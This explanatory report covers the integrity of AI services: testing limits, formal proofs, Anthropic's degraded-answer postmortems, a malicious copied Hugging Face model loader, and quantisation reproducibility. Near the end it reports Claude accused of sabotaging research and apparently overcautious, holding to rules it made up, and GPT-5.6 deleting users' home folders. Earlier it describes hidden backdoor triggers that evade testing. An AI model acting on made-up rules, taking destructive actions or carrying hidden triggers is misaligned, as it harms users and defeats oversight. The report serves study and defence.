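# Integrity of Networked AI Systems: Finding Bugs and Compromise, Tracing Intrusions, and How Faults Spread

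## What has to be checked in an AI system, and why testing alone cannot settle it

An AI service is a computer system that uses a trained model, today usually a large language model, to answer requests. It is a network of parts from many makers, although it looks like one program from outside, and a wrong answer can start in any part. Such a system has integrity if its parts are what their makers intended and nobody has changed them without authority. Engineers have worked on the integrity of ordinary software since at least the 1970s, and most of their methods also apply to AI services. Some work poorly there, because the model at the centre of the service is a file of numbers whose behaviour nobody specified in advance.

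### The parts behind one request

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's assistant to move a Thursday flight to Friday. The company's server adds its own instructions and sends the text to a model provider. The provider's software splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and produces. The model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The inference software loads the weights, processes the customer's tokens alongside other users' tokens, and computes new tokens one at a time. To save money, the provider may have quantised the weights beforehand, which means storing them at lower numerical precision.

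The inference software depends on the chips and on the compiler that translates it into instructions for them. Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic, and their drivers may compile a program only when it runs. Donaldson (2026), who has long experience of testing such compilers, points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that a developer therefore cannot easily anticipate the compiler's bugs. The provider and the travel company also both import packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that outsiders maintain. The system also depends on data, including the examples that shaped the weights during training and the booking records that the assistant looks up.

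The assistant is an agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans, the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and the scaffold supplies tools and memory. To rebook the flight, the assistant calls a booking tool and presents a credential (a password or key that grants access). The airline may have its own agent at the other end, and the travel company cannot inspect it. Reid and colleagues warn of failures that arise between agents of different organisations, where no single organisation's controls reach.

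Even the text in a booking record has to be checked. Fred Cohen argued in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that there is no fundamental difference between data and programs, because whether information serves as one or the other depends on what interprets it. A database stores a note on a booking as a string of characters, but a language model that reads the note may follow it as an instruction.

### Bugs, compromises and the route to a wrong answer

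A bug is an unintended defect in design, code or configuration. A compromise occurs when an adversary accesses or changes part of the system without authorisation. The two need different checks. Comparing copies of a buggy release will never reveal the bug, because every copy is identical to the original. A tampered copy differs from the original, but tests may miss the tampering because the copy may behave correctly on every request its owner tries.

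Engineers also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, such as a bug or a bad chip. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is incorrect service visible from outside the system. Suppose the travel company's code mishandles 29 February. The fault may have no effect for years, until that date arrives and the program stores the wrong day in memory (the error). The customer then receives a ticket for the wrong flight (the failure).

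If another routine overwrites the wrong date before anyone uses it, the chain stops and no failure follows. Inside a language model, it is hard to predict whether an error will lead to a failure. One slightly wrong number, perhaps from a chip that miscalculates without raising an alarm, may leave the chosen token unchanged, or it may change that token and all the text after it. The chain can also continue into another system. The airline's computer receives a well-formed request for the wrong day and carries it out, so the travel company's failure becomes a fault in the airline's system.

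### Hashes and signatures

The easiest way to check a file is with a hash, a short value computed from the file that, in practice, always changes if the file does. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the input is a one-line settings file or several hundred gigabytes of weights. The publisher posts the hash, and the recipient recomputes it from their copy and compares the two.

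An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the posted hash. Publishers therefore add a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed this particular file. The file may still be unsafe, because the signer may have overlooked a bug, and anyone who steals the key can sign any file.

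Both methods also cover only the files that somebody checks. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, describes a design by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, for a doctored compiler. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret way in for its author. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds the same trick to that version. An administrator could read every line of source code for both programs, match every source file to its hash, and still run a login program that contains the secret way in.

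### Exposed, touched, altered

Much of the confusion after a break-in comes from using the word "affected" for three different situations. A part is exposed if the intruder could have reached it, touched if the evidence indicates that the intruder read or ran it, and altered if the intruder changed it. Suppose someone steals a credential for a store of forty model files. All forty are exposed. The access log records downloads of three, so those three are touched, and if one file no longer matches its published hash, it is altered.

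Each finding needs its own kind of evidence. To establish exposure, investigators need a map of who can reach what. The number of exposed parts can grow quickly because access is transitive. Cohen showed that if information can pass from A to B and from B to C, it can pass from A to C, whether or not B knows. To show that the intruder altered a file, investigators need a trustworthy hash or copy from before the intrusion. To show that the intruder touched a part, they need logs, which may never have existed. When Cohen examined several systems of the early 1980s, none recorded the owner of a program that another user ran. Where the log is missing, investigators can say only that the part was exposed.

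### What a proof covers

Some software can be proved free of bugs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the innermost program of a computer and has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine all the software that runs on it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code always follows a written specification.

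The kernel's correctness proof connects three layers. An abstract specification describes what each call to the kernel does, but not how. An executable specification, generated from a prototype, fixes the data structures and algorithms. The third layer is the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof shows that each layer refines the one above it, meaning that the upper layer allows everything the lower one can do. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked the proof, which is 200,000 lines long including supporting libraries. Given the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and returns from every call.

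The exercise also gave ordinary debugging a fair test. Student projects and work on a second processor type had exposed 16 defects in the code before the main verification work began. Verification found another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification. In one place, the code compared a value with NULL, although the hardware signals "no interrupt" with 0xFF. Some of these mistakes could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

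All this took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4. One later feature changed less than 5% of the code but took another person-year of proof work. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. The project's current list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, no longer includes the compiler on some processor types, because an automatic tool now verifies its output. The proofs still assume that about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, and the guarantee does not hold if the chip is faulty or a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

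For AI, the most important assumption is that the specification is right. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof leaves the code with any bugs the specification has. This is tolerable for a kernel because experts know what a kernel should do and can write it down.

The correct behavior of inference software can also be written down precisely, because a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes the next token as a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding text. Donaldson and colleagues in London and Lausanne have recently started a project, Keystone, to prove that fast inference software computes this function even with its shortcuts for sharing memory and grouping requests. The effort of writing proofs may be less of an obstacle than it was in 2009. In Donaldson's experience, the leading models of late 2025 were much better at writing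 formal proofs than earlier ones, and nobody has to trust the model, because a conventional checker rejects a proof that does not hold.

If Keystone succeeds, it will show whether a service runs its weights faithfully, but not whether those weights produce acceptable answers. No specification exists for most of what people want from a language model. For example, nobody has a formula for "rebook the customer sensibly and keep other people's itineraries private". Software could translate such wishes into logic, but a proof checker will not catch a mistranslation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that these translations are mostly well formed but often mean the wrong thing, so a proof built on them risks false assurance.

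### Why no program can catch every bad program

There is a mathematical limit on any general detector, a program that inspects other programs and picks out the bad ones. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. This limit is narrower than people sometimes claim, since it applies only to what programs do when they run. It is easy, for example, to decide whether a program's text contains the word "delete".

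Cohen showed that no program can perfectly detect viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, infects other files if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". Either verdict would be wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Evans reaches the same conclusion by a different argument in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Any program can be modified so that its own file changes go to a scratch area and an infection routine runs after it finishes. The modified program is a virus exactly if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible in the 1930s.

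These results rule out a detector that always gives an answer and is right about every possible program. They don't rule out a detector that is nearly always right, one whose mistakes are all false alarms, or a monitor that watches a running program and blocks certain actions. The results also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has only finitely many states, so one could in principle run a program until a state repeats. But Evans's example, a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory, has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (his essay mistakenly prints 81), which is too many for this method to be practical.

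The limit does apply to agents that write and run code. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers a gatekeeper who must approve or refuse each program that an AI assistant submits. The rule is that no program may ever open a certain safe. Anyone who watches a program for long enough will catch any violation, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every program that obeys the rule. In one example, a program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have failed to settle since the eighteenth century.

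Programs like this are rare in practice. From simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. He also shows that a gatekeeper can still work from a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Cohen had similarly noted in 1984 that any particular virus can be detected by some particular scheme. His own sample virus put the number 1234567 at the head of each infected file, so a scanner only had to look for that number. He added that a virus writer who knew of the scanner would change the number.

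Rice's theorem does not apply to a model's weights taken alone, since computing one token takes a fixed number of steps. But there are too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 different prompts of just ten tokens. Weaker guarantees can still be useful. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a method for examining a model's output distribution and resolving every output whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers formal bounds on the probability of harmful output from a fixed prompt. The second method relies on a separate judge of what counts as harmful, so a smaller version of the specification problem remains, and each bound applies only to the prompt for which it was computed.

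### What a clean test run is worth

That leaves testing, which works on systems of any size. Donaldson moved from proofs to fuzzing, the testing of software with random inputs, because fuzzing found real bugs in large programs. One of his group's tools found more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, a language for GPU programs. Another altered graphics programs in ways that should not change the picture, then compared the pictures. It found bugs in every GPU and driver the group tried. One of these bugs let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs.

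He also repeats the old warning of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. A clean run is still worth something, and a short calculation gives the amount. Let p be the probability that a single random test fails. If n tests are independent, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. Find the p for which this equals 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

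If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing n tests without a failure, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. A service that handles ten million requests a day could stay within that bound and still fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires three million tests without a failure.

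Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand variations on fifty templates provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent tests. The formula also assumes that testers recognise wrong answers, which is often the hardest part of testing a language model. The result applies only to the version tested, not to the system after its next update.

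The bound is almost useless against an adversary. Suppose someone has planted a hidden trigger in the model, so that it misbehaves only after a particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random five-token sequence has a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching the trigger. Ten thousand random tests will almost certainly find no failures, and the conclusion that random inputs fail less than 0.03% of the time will be true. But the attacker can send the trigger every time, so his inputs fail 100% of the time. An attacker who has only found an ordinary bug can likewise repeat the request that causes it as often as he likes.

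The cases that follow cover three questions about networked AI systems: whether the system is free of bugs and tampering, which parts an intruder touched if someone has broken in, and how far a fault in one part spreads.

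## Bugs in a running service: Claude's degraded answers in 2025 and 2026

In early August 2025, users of Claude, a family of language models from the company Anthropic, began complaining that its answers had got worse. The causes were three bugs in the software around the models, not an intrusion, and the last fix did not reach every customer until 18 September. In March and April 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and there were again three causes. Anthropic published a technical account of each episode. Although the company had tests, reviewers and employees who used the product every day, it served bad answers for weeks both times.

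### Three bugs at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the first episode. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own API or through the Amazon and Google clouds. Engineers have to check every change on every combination of chip and platform.

From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for a coming feature, prompts of up to a million tokens, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. Anthropic does not explain why, but Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guesses that the servers ran a differently trained version of the model. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests over servers, greatly increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August,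 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

A second bug, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers, began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

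The third bug went live on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). It was in Google's compiler for TPUs and affected how the software picks the next token.

### How the software picks a token

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the inference software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

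Tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability, and in a long answer one of them will eventually be drawn and produce nonsense. Top-p sampling prevents this by keeping the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9% for Claude, and drawing only from those. Suppose the travel assistant has written "Your new flight leaves on", and the model gives "Friday" 90%, "Saturday" 7%, "Monday" 2.5% and all other tokens together 0.5%. With a 99% threshold, the software keeps the three days, because the first two add up to only 97%, and drops everything else.

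To do this it has to sort the probabilities, which is slow, especially since each Claude model is spread over tens of chips or more. Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which quickly finds most of the k highest values in a list. Google engineers had designed it for searching databases, as Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, describe. The chip divides the list into L bins, keeps only the best value in each bin, and sorts the survivors. A value from the true top K can get lost if it shares a bin with a better one. The expected share that survives is

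((L − 1)/L)^(K − 1).

The chip needs about 4,900 bins to keep 99% of the top 50 on average. The formula slightly overestimates the loss, because it counts every value in a shared bin as lost even though the highest one survives. The highest value overall is always the highest in its bin, so a correct implementation cannot lose it. The shortcut should only ever drop a few unlikely tokens.

### The workaround and the fault underneath

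In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They shipped a workaround, and in August 2025 they traced the cause to a mismatch in precision.

Claude computes its probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, which holds only two or three significant digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, so a compiler setting, on by default, lets the compiler run some operations at 32 bits to save time. As a result, two steps of the same calculation could differ on which token was most probable. In a simplified example, a token has a probability of 0.4012, which rounds to 0.4004 in bf16. If one step finds the maximum at 32 bits and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value is at least 0.4012, the second step drops the most probable token.

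On 26 August the engineers deployed a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch. They removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that the chips process together), the compiled version of approximate top-k returned completely wrong results, sometimes omitting the most probable token. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

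The bug was very hard to pin down because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The compiler had turned correct source code into wrong instructions. This is the compiler problem that Donaldson describes, and a proof like seL4's did not originally cover it.

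Anthropic confirmed the bug in its small model, Haiku 3.5, and rolled back the change on that model on 4 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, lists two bugs as resolved on 9 September. On 12 September Anthropic added that one of them had also affected Opus 3, after noticing user reports consistent with that bug. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there too. They then switched to exact top-k, which turned out to have a much smaller performance penalty than it once had.

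### One bug and two decisions in spring 2026

Willison (2026) observed that the complaints in the second episode had real causes, which were in the harness around the model. The models and the inference software were not affected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes three changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the program, but users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Most users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

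Anthropic's engineers made the change of 26 March to save money on resumed sessions. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also cache recently processed text and delete it after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after more than an hour, the servers had to process the whole conversation again, so the engineers decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of a bug, every later request in the session also made the servers discard all but the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost.

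Claude kept working with less and less record of why. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The constant deletions also made the cached text useless, and Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits early. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the text that Claude Code sends with every request, limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. A later test showed a 3% drop in scores for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

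Only the caching problem was clearly a bug, since the code did something its developers had not intended. The lower effort setting worked as designed, and Anthropic calls it the wrong trade-off. The length instruction is harder to classify. Nobody meant to damage the model's coding, but the software delivered exactly the words Anthropic had chosen, so it is fairer to call it a bad decision made on too little evidence. All three causes in the 2025 episode were bugs, although a load-balancing change that was harmless in itself led to the worst days of the routing error.

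### How the checks missed them

In 2025 Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and "canary" releases, which go to a small group of users first. It concedes that its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a coding agent that writes one wrong line may fix it after the program crashes and still pass the benchmark. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where things had gone wrong. Users' reports contradicted one another because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms.

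The caching bug of 2026 got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and everyday use by staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so short tests missed it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Once the investigation began, the engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They later had two of the company's own models review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

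Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the length instruction. Anthropic saw the drop only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations.

### The arithmetic of a rare fault

Even a good test would have struggled with the routing error in its first weeks. Suppose a bug hits a fraction f of requests and lowers the pass rate on those by d. The average pass rate then falls by only fd. To notice this, engineers compare n answers from before the change with n from after it. If the normal pass rate is p, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error, or typical random wobble, of √(2p(1 − p)/n). With the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detection requires the true drop to be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

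n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/(fd)².

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general version for tests of language models. Anthropic has not published p or d for any of its bugs, so the table uses an assumed normal pass rate of 80% and three possible values of d.

| Share of requests hit (f) | d = 30 points | d = 10 points | d = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (routing error at first) | 444,000 | 4 million | 16 million |
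| 16% (its worst hour) | 1,100 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 100% | about 30 | about 260 | about 1,000 |

The number of answers needed to detect the problem is inversely proportional to the square of the share of misrouted requests, so when that share rose twentyfold, the number needed fell by a factor of 400. In early August no ordinary benchmark could have detected the problem, because the routing error would have moved the average score by a quarter of a point. *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics library for such comparisons, warns that even a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often noise.

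By 31 August, 1,100 answers might have been enough to reveal the bug, but Anthropic's evaluations still did not find it, so sample size cannot be the whole explanation. Either the tests did not pass through the faulty routing or the loss per request was much smaller than 30 points. Anthropic's remarks about missing production tests and about Claude's recoveries suggest some of both. The first tests of the length instruction lacked the right tasks. Sample size was not the problem there either, because the instruction applied to every request and, under the same assumptions, about 2,800 answers per group would reveal a 3-point drop.

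*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. An engineer who planned a test using those standard errors would need roughly three to six times as many answers as expected.

### The remedies against the arithmetic

After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations. The best way to get them is to ask both versions the same questions and look only at those where the results differ. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test compares the number of questions that only the old version gets right with the number that only the new version gets right. If the two versions are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either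 one, so a clear surplus in one direction means that the model got worse or better. Treating the two runs as independent typically exaggerates the noise by a factor of about 2.2.

The paired comparison requires roughly 8 × (flip rate) / (fd)² questions. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% of answers flipped when they ran the same model twice with the same command, and up to 2.8% when they changed the chips or the serving software. At a flip rate of 3%, detecting the early routing error would take about 42,000 questions instead of 444,000. But those flip rates are for temperature zero. At a temperature of 0.3, about 20% of answers flipped on a large benchmark, which would raise the requirement to 280,000 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends averaging many answers to each question, which removes much of this noise but multiplies the number of requests.

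The method works well for faults that affect every request. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, one compressed model with 70 billion parameters fell from 57% correct to 18%, which pointed to a bug in the serving program vLLM. They also claim they can confidently detect drops of 0.3%. The evidence for that is weaker, since their example has p-values between 0.025 and 0.08 on three tests, and their rule raises an alarm if any of the three is below 0.05. In one benchmark, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions never flipped in ten noisy runs, so engineers who are only looking for damage can leave those out.

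Anthropic also promised to run quality checks continuously on its production systems. If the test requests are routed like everyone else's, 0.8% of them will reach the wrong servers and the figure of 444,000 still applies. Testing each group of servers separately takes far fewer answers, because a fault that touches 0.8% of all traffic may touch all the traffic in one group, and then a few dozen answers can reveal a 30-point loss. Engineers could find the routing error without testing answers at all, by logging the length of each request and the type of server that handled it. Any 375 or so entries in that log would have a 95% chance of including a misrouted request. A simple program can also count stray characters, and Anthropic has added such a test to its release process. These direct checks are better than any average, but engineers must first think of the fault they are looking for.

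In April 2026, Anthropic promised to gradually roll out changes that could make the model less capable. Gradual rollout limits the harm from a bad change but does not make a rare fault easier to detect. If a service with ten million requests a day sends 1% of them to a new version, the trial covers 100,000 a day. Detecting a fault like the early routing error would then take four or five days, even if someone could mark every answer right or wrong, which is impossible for most customers' requests. A longer trial would at least have included some sessions that stood idle for an hour.

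Users found most of these problems, partly because of sticky routing. For a programmer whose conversation was stuck on the wrong server, f was close to 100%, and a few dozen requests were enough to notice a large drop in quality. Anthropic credits specific, reproducible reports in both episodes. But people also complain when nothing has changed, and in early August 2025 Anthropic could not tell those complaints from reports of a real problem.

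OpenAI tried to get more out of such reports when users complained about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes a feedback command that let engineers trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had served it. They found no single large cause. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI removed without saying whether the chips computed wrongly. A bug in token sampling made the model switch languages in mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Detecting a fault that rare from average pass rates would have taken about 4.5 million answers per group, even if the pass rate fell by 30 points in the affected sessions, but a user can report it after seeing one paragraph turn into Korean. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers, and six months later Anthropic promised to do the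 same for "a larger share" of its staff.

### Only the company sees the logs

Anthropic wrote both accounts itself, and outsiders can check little of them. They could check directly by replaying the service's outputs against a reference copy of the model, but nobody outside Anthropic has one for Claude. Kellogg appreciated the detail in the first postmortem but felt it was still the minimum level of transparency and that users are owed more. He has a point, since Anthropic gives the share of requests that each routing problem affected but not how much worse the answers were.

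OpenAI's later admissions have been shorter. According to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, a secondary source, the head of Codex acknowledged in a May 2026 post that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 for 48 hours. In July he explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). To make a temporary folder, the model would try to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and then delete the home folder by mistake. A handful of reports had prompted the investigation.

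In both episodes Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. In June 2026, however, it deliberately held back some answers. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), the company placed hidden restrictions on requests about building advanced language models during the first two days of a new model, Fable 5. Anthropic dropped the practice on 10 June, and in November a spokesman, Edwin Arbus, called it a mistake and said it had affected about 0.03% of traffic. If the restrictions caused a 30-point loss, detecting it with random requests would have taken more than 300 million answers per group, while someone who suspected the right topic could have detected it with a few dozen.

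Arbus was responding to new complaints that Claude sabotaged its users' AI research. He denied this and blamed excessive caution, saying that during long tasks the model sometimes holds too strictly to rules it has made up itself. Some of the users had offered Claude's own confessions as proof. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* quotes the software founder Drew Breunig, who considers these confessions worthless because the model almost always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right.

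## Is this the model that was released? Checking files and served outputs

When Claude's answers got worse, Anthropic could inspect its own servers. People who download a model, or rent one from a company that did not make it, need another way to tell whether they got the model its maker released. Someone who downloads a model can compare the file with the original byte for byte. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives only text, which can differ between servers even when they all run the released model.

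### What a signature covers

Some publishers now sign their models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) names two signing systems in use, Sigstore Model Signing and the one in Nvidia's model catalogue, NGC. The publisher signs a list of the hashes of all the released files, so one signature covers every file.

A valid signature does not show that the key holder is honest, because a publisher can train harmful behaviour into a model and then sign it. That problem belongs to the case on backdoors. The signature may also cover scripts that come with the weights, but it shows only that they have not changed since they were signed, so they could still be malicious.

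People who run models on their own computers mostly use quantised versions, which are usually made by someone other than the model's maker. The maker's signature covers the original weights, so it does not match the quantised file. Whoever quantised the model can sign the new file, but this proves only where the file came from. Someone who added a backdoor during quantisation could also sign the result.

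### A copied page with a malicious loader

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that The Hacker News (2026) describes as a tool for finding and removing personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitation's page copied OpenAI's almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation, except that it told users to run a file called start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems.

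The loader began with decoy code that printed fake training output. It then called a misleadingly named function, "_verify_checksum_integrity", which switched off the security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. After two more downloads, a program on the victim's computer collected browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Macs and Linux machines, the command failed and the loader hid the error.

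The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that looked machine-generated. Nobody has published a count of real victims. Hugging Face removed the repository, and HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run its files on Windows to wipe the machine and change every password stored on it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April, with nearly the same loader.

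Hashes would not have helped here, because the attacker also controlled the page where users would have looked for them. The theft program was not in the repository, and the loader got its instructions from an outside site, so the attacker could replace the malware without changing any file that a user might have hashed. A signature would have protected only users who insisted on OpenAI's own key, because the attacker could have signed with another. Users who loaded the weights with their own software and ran none of the scripts would have been safe from this attack.

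### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Programmers have long faced the same problem, because people run a compiler's output and not the source code. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson pointed out that the author of a doctored compiler, like the one in the first section, can delete the trick from the compiler's source code, and the compiler will still insert it whenever it compiles a new version of itself. He concluded that nobody can fully trust a program they did not write themselves.

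David A. Wheeler replied with a test called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral thesis. An administrator might suspect compiler A even though its source code looks clean. To run the test, she needs that source code and a second compiler, T, from an unrelated maker.

1. She compiles A's source code with T and gets a new compiler, B. Its bytes differ from A's because T translates differently, but it should do what A's source code prescribes.
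2. She compiles A's source code again, this time with B, and gets a third compiler, C.
3. She compares C with A, byte for byte.

If A is clean and its maker compiled it with an earlier copy of itself, A and B come from the same source code. They must give the same output for the same input, so C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's trick, B doesn't, because T isn't rigged to insert it. C is therefore clean and differs from A.

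T may have flaws, as long as it translates this source code correctly and does not contain the same trick. To evade the test, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers. But the test works only if an untampered compiler always produces the same bytes from the same input, because otherwise a harmless difference looks like an attack.

Much ordinary software now meets this condition. Volunteers rebuild programs from source and compare the results with the published versions. According to Liu and Tsai, more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, match in these tests.

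### Honest conversions that do not match

Liu and Tsai examined whether anyone could check quantised models in the same way. In August 2026 they looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home. Two had no weights file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion exactly. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148, and 19 named the version of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

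Those settings matter because computers round their results. A processor can compute a × b + c in two steps, rounding after each, or in one fused step, rounding once. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might compute 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. In two steps, the machine rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting and gets 0.01, while in one fused step it subtracts from the exact product and gets 0.0088.

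Llama.cpp stores weights in small blocks, each with its own scale. Each weight is stored as a small whole number, which the software later multiplies by the scale. For each block, the program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, rounding can determine which one it picks, and that choice also changes the stored whole numbers. Liu and Tsai quantised the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux PC with default settings, and the files differed in three of the four formats they tried. When they switched off the fused step, the files matched in all four. Switching it off had no measurable effect on quality, but it is on by default.

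They then tried to reproduce the files of one publisher who kept better records than most. He had released the original weights, the calibration data and the llama.cpp version for four models. Using only the information on his pages, they could not reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. They then added the rounding setting and the precision he had chosen for each part of the model, and tested eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each model. On a PC, they matched seven of the eight exactly. The remaining file came from an older version of llama.cpp whose output depends on finer details of the processor, and they could not match it on any of their six set-ups.

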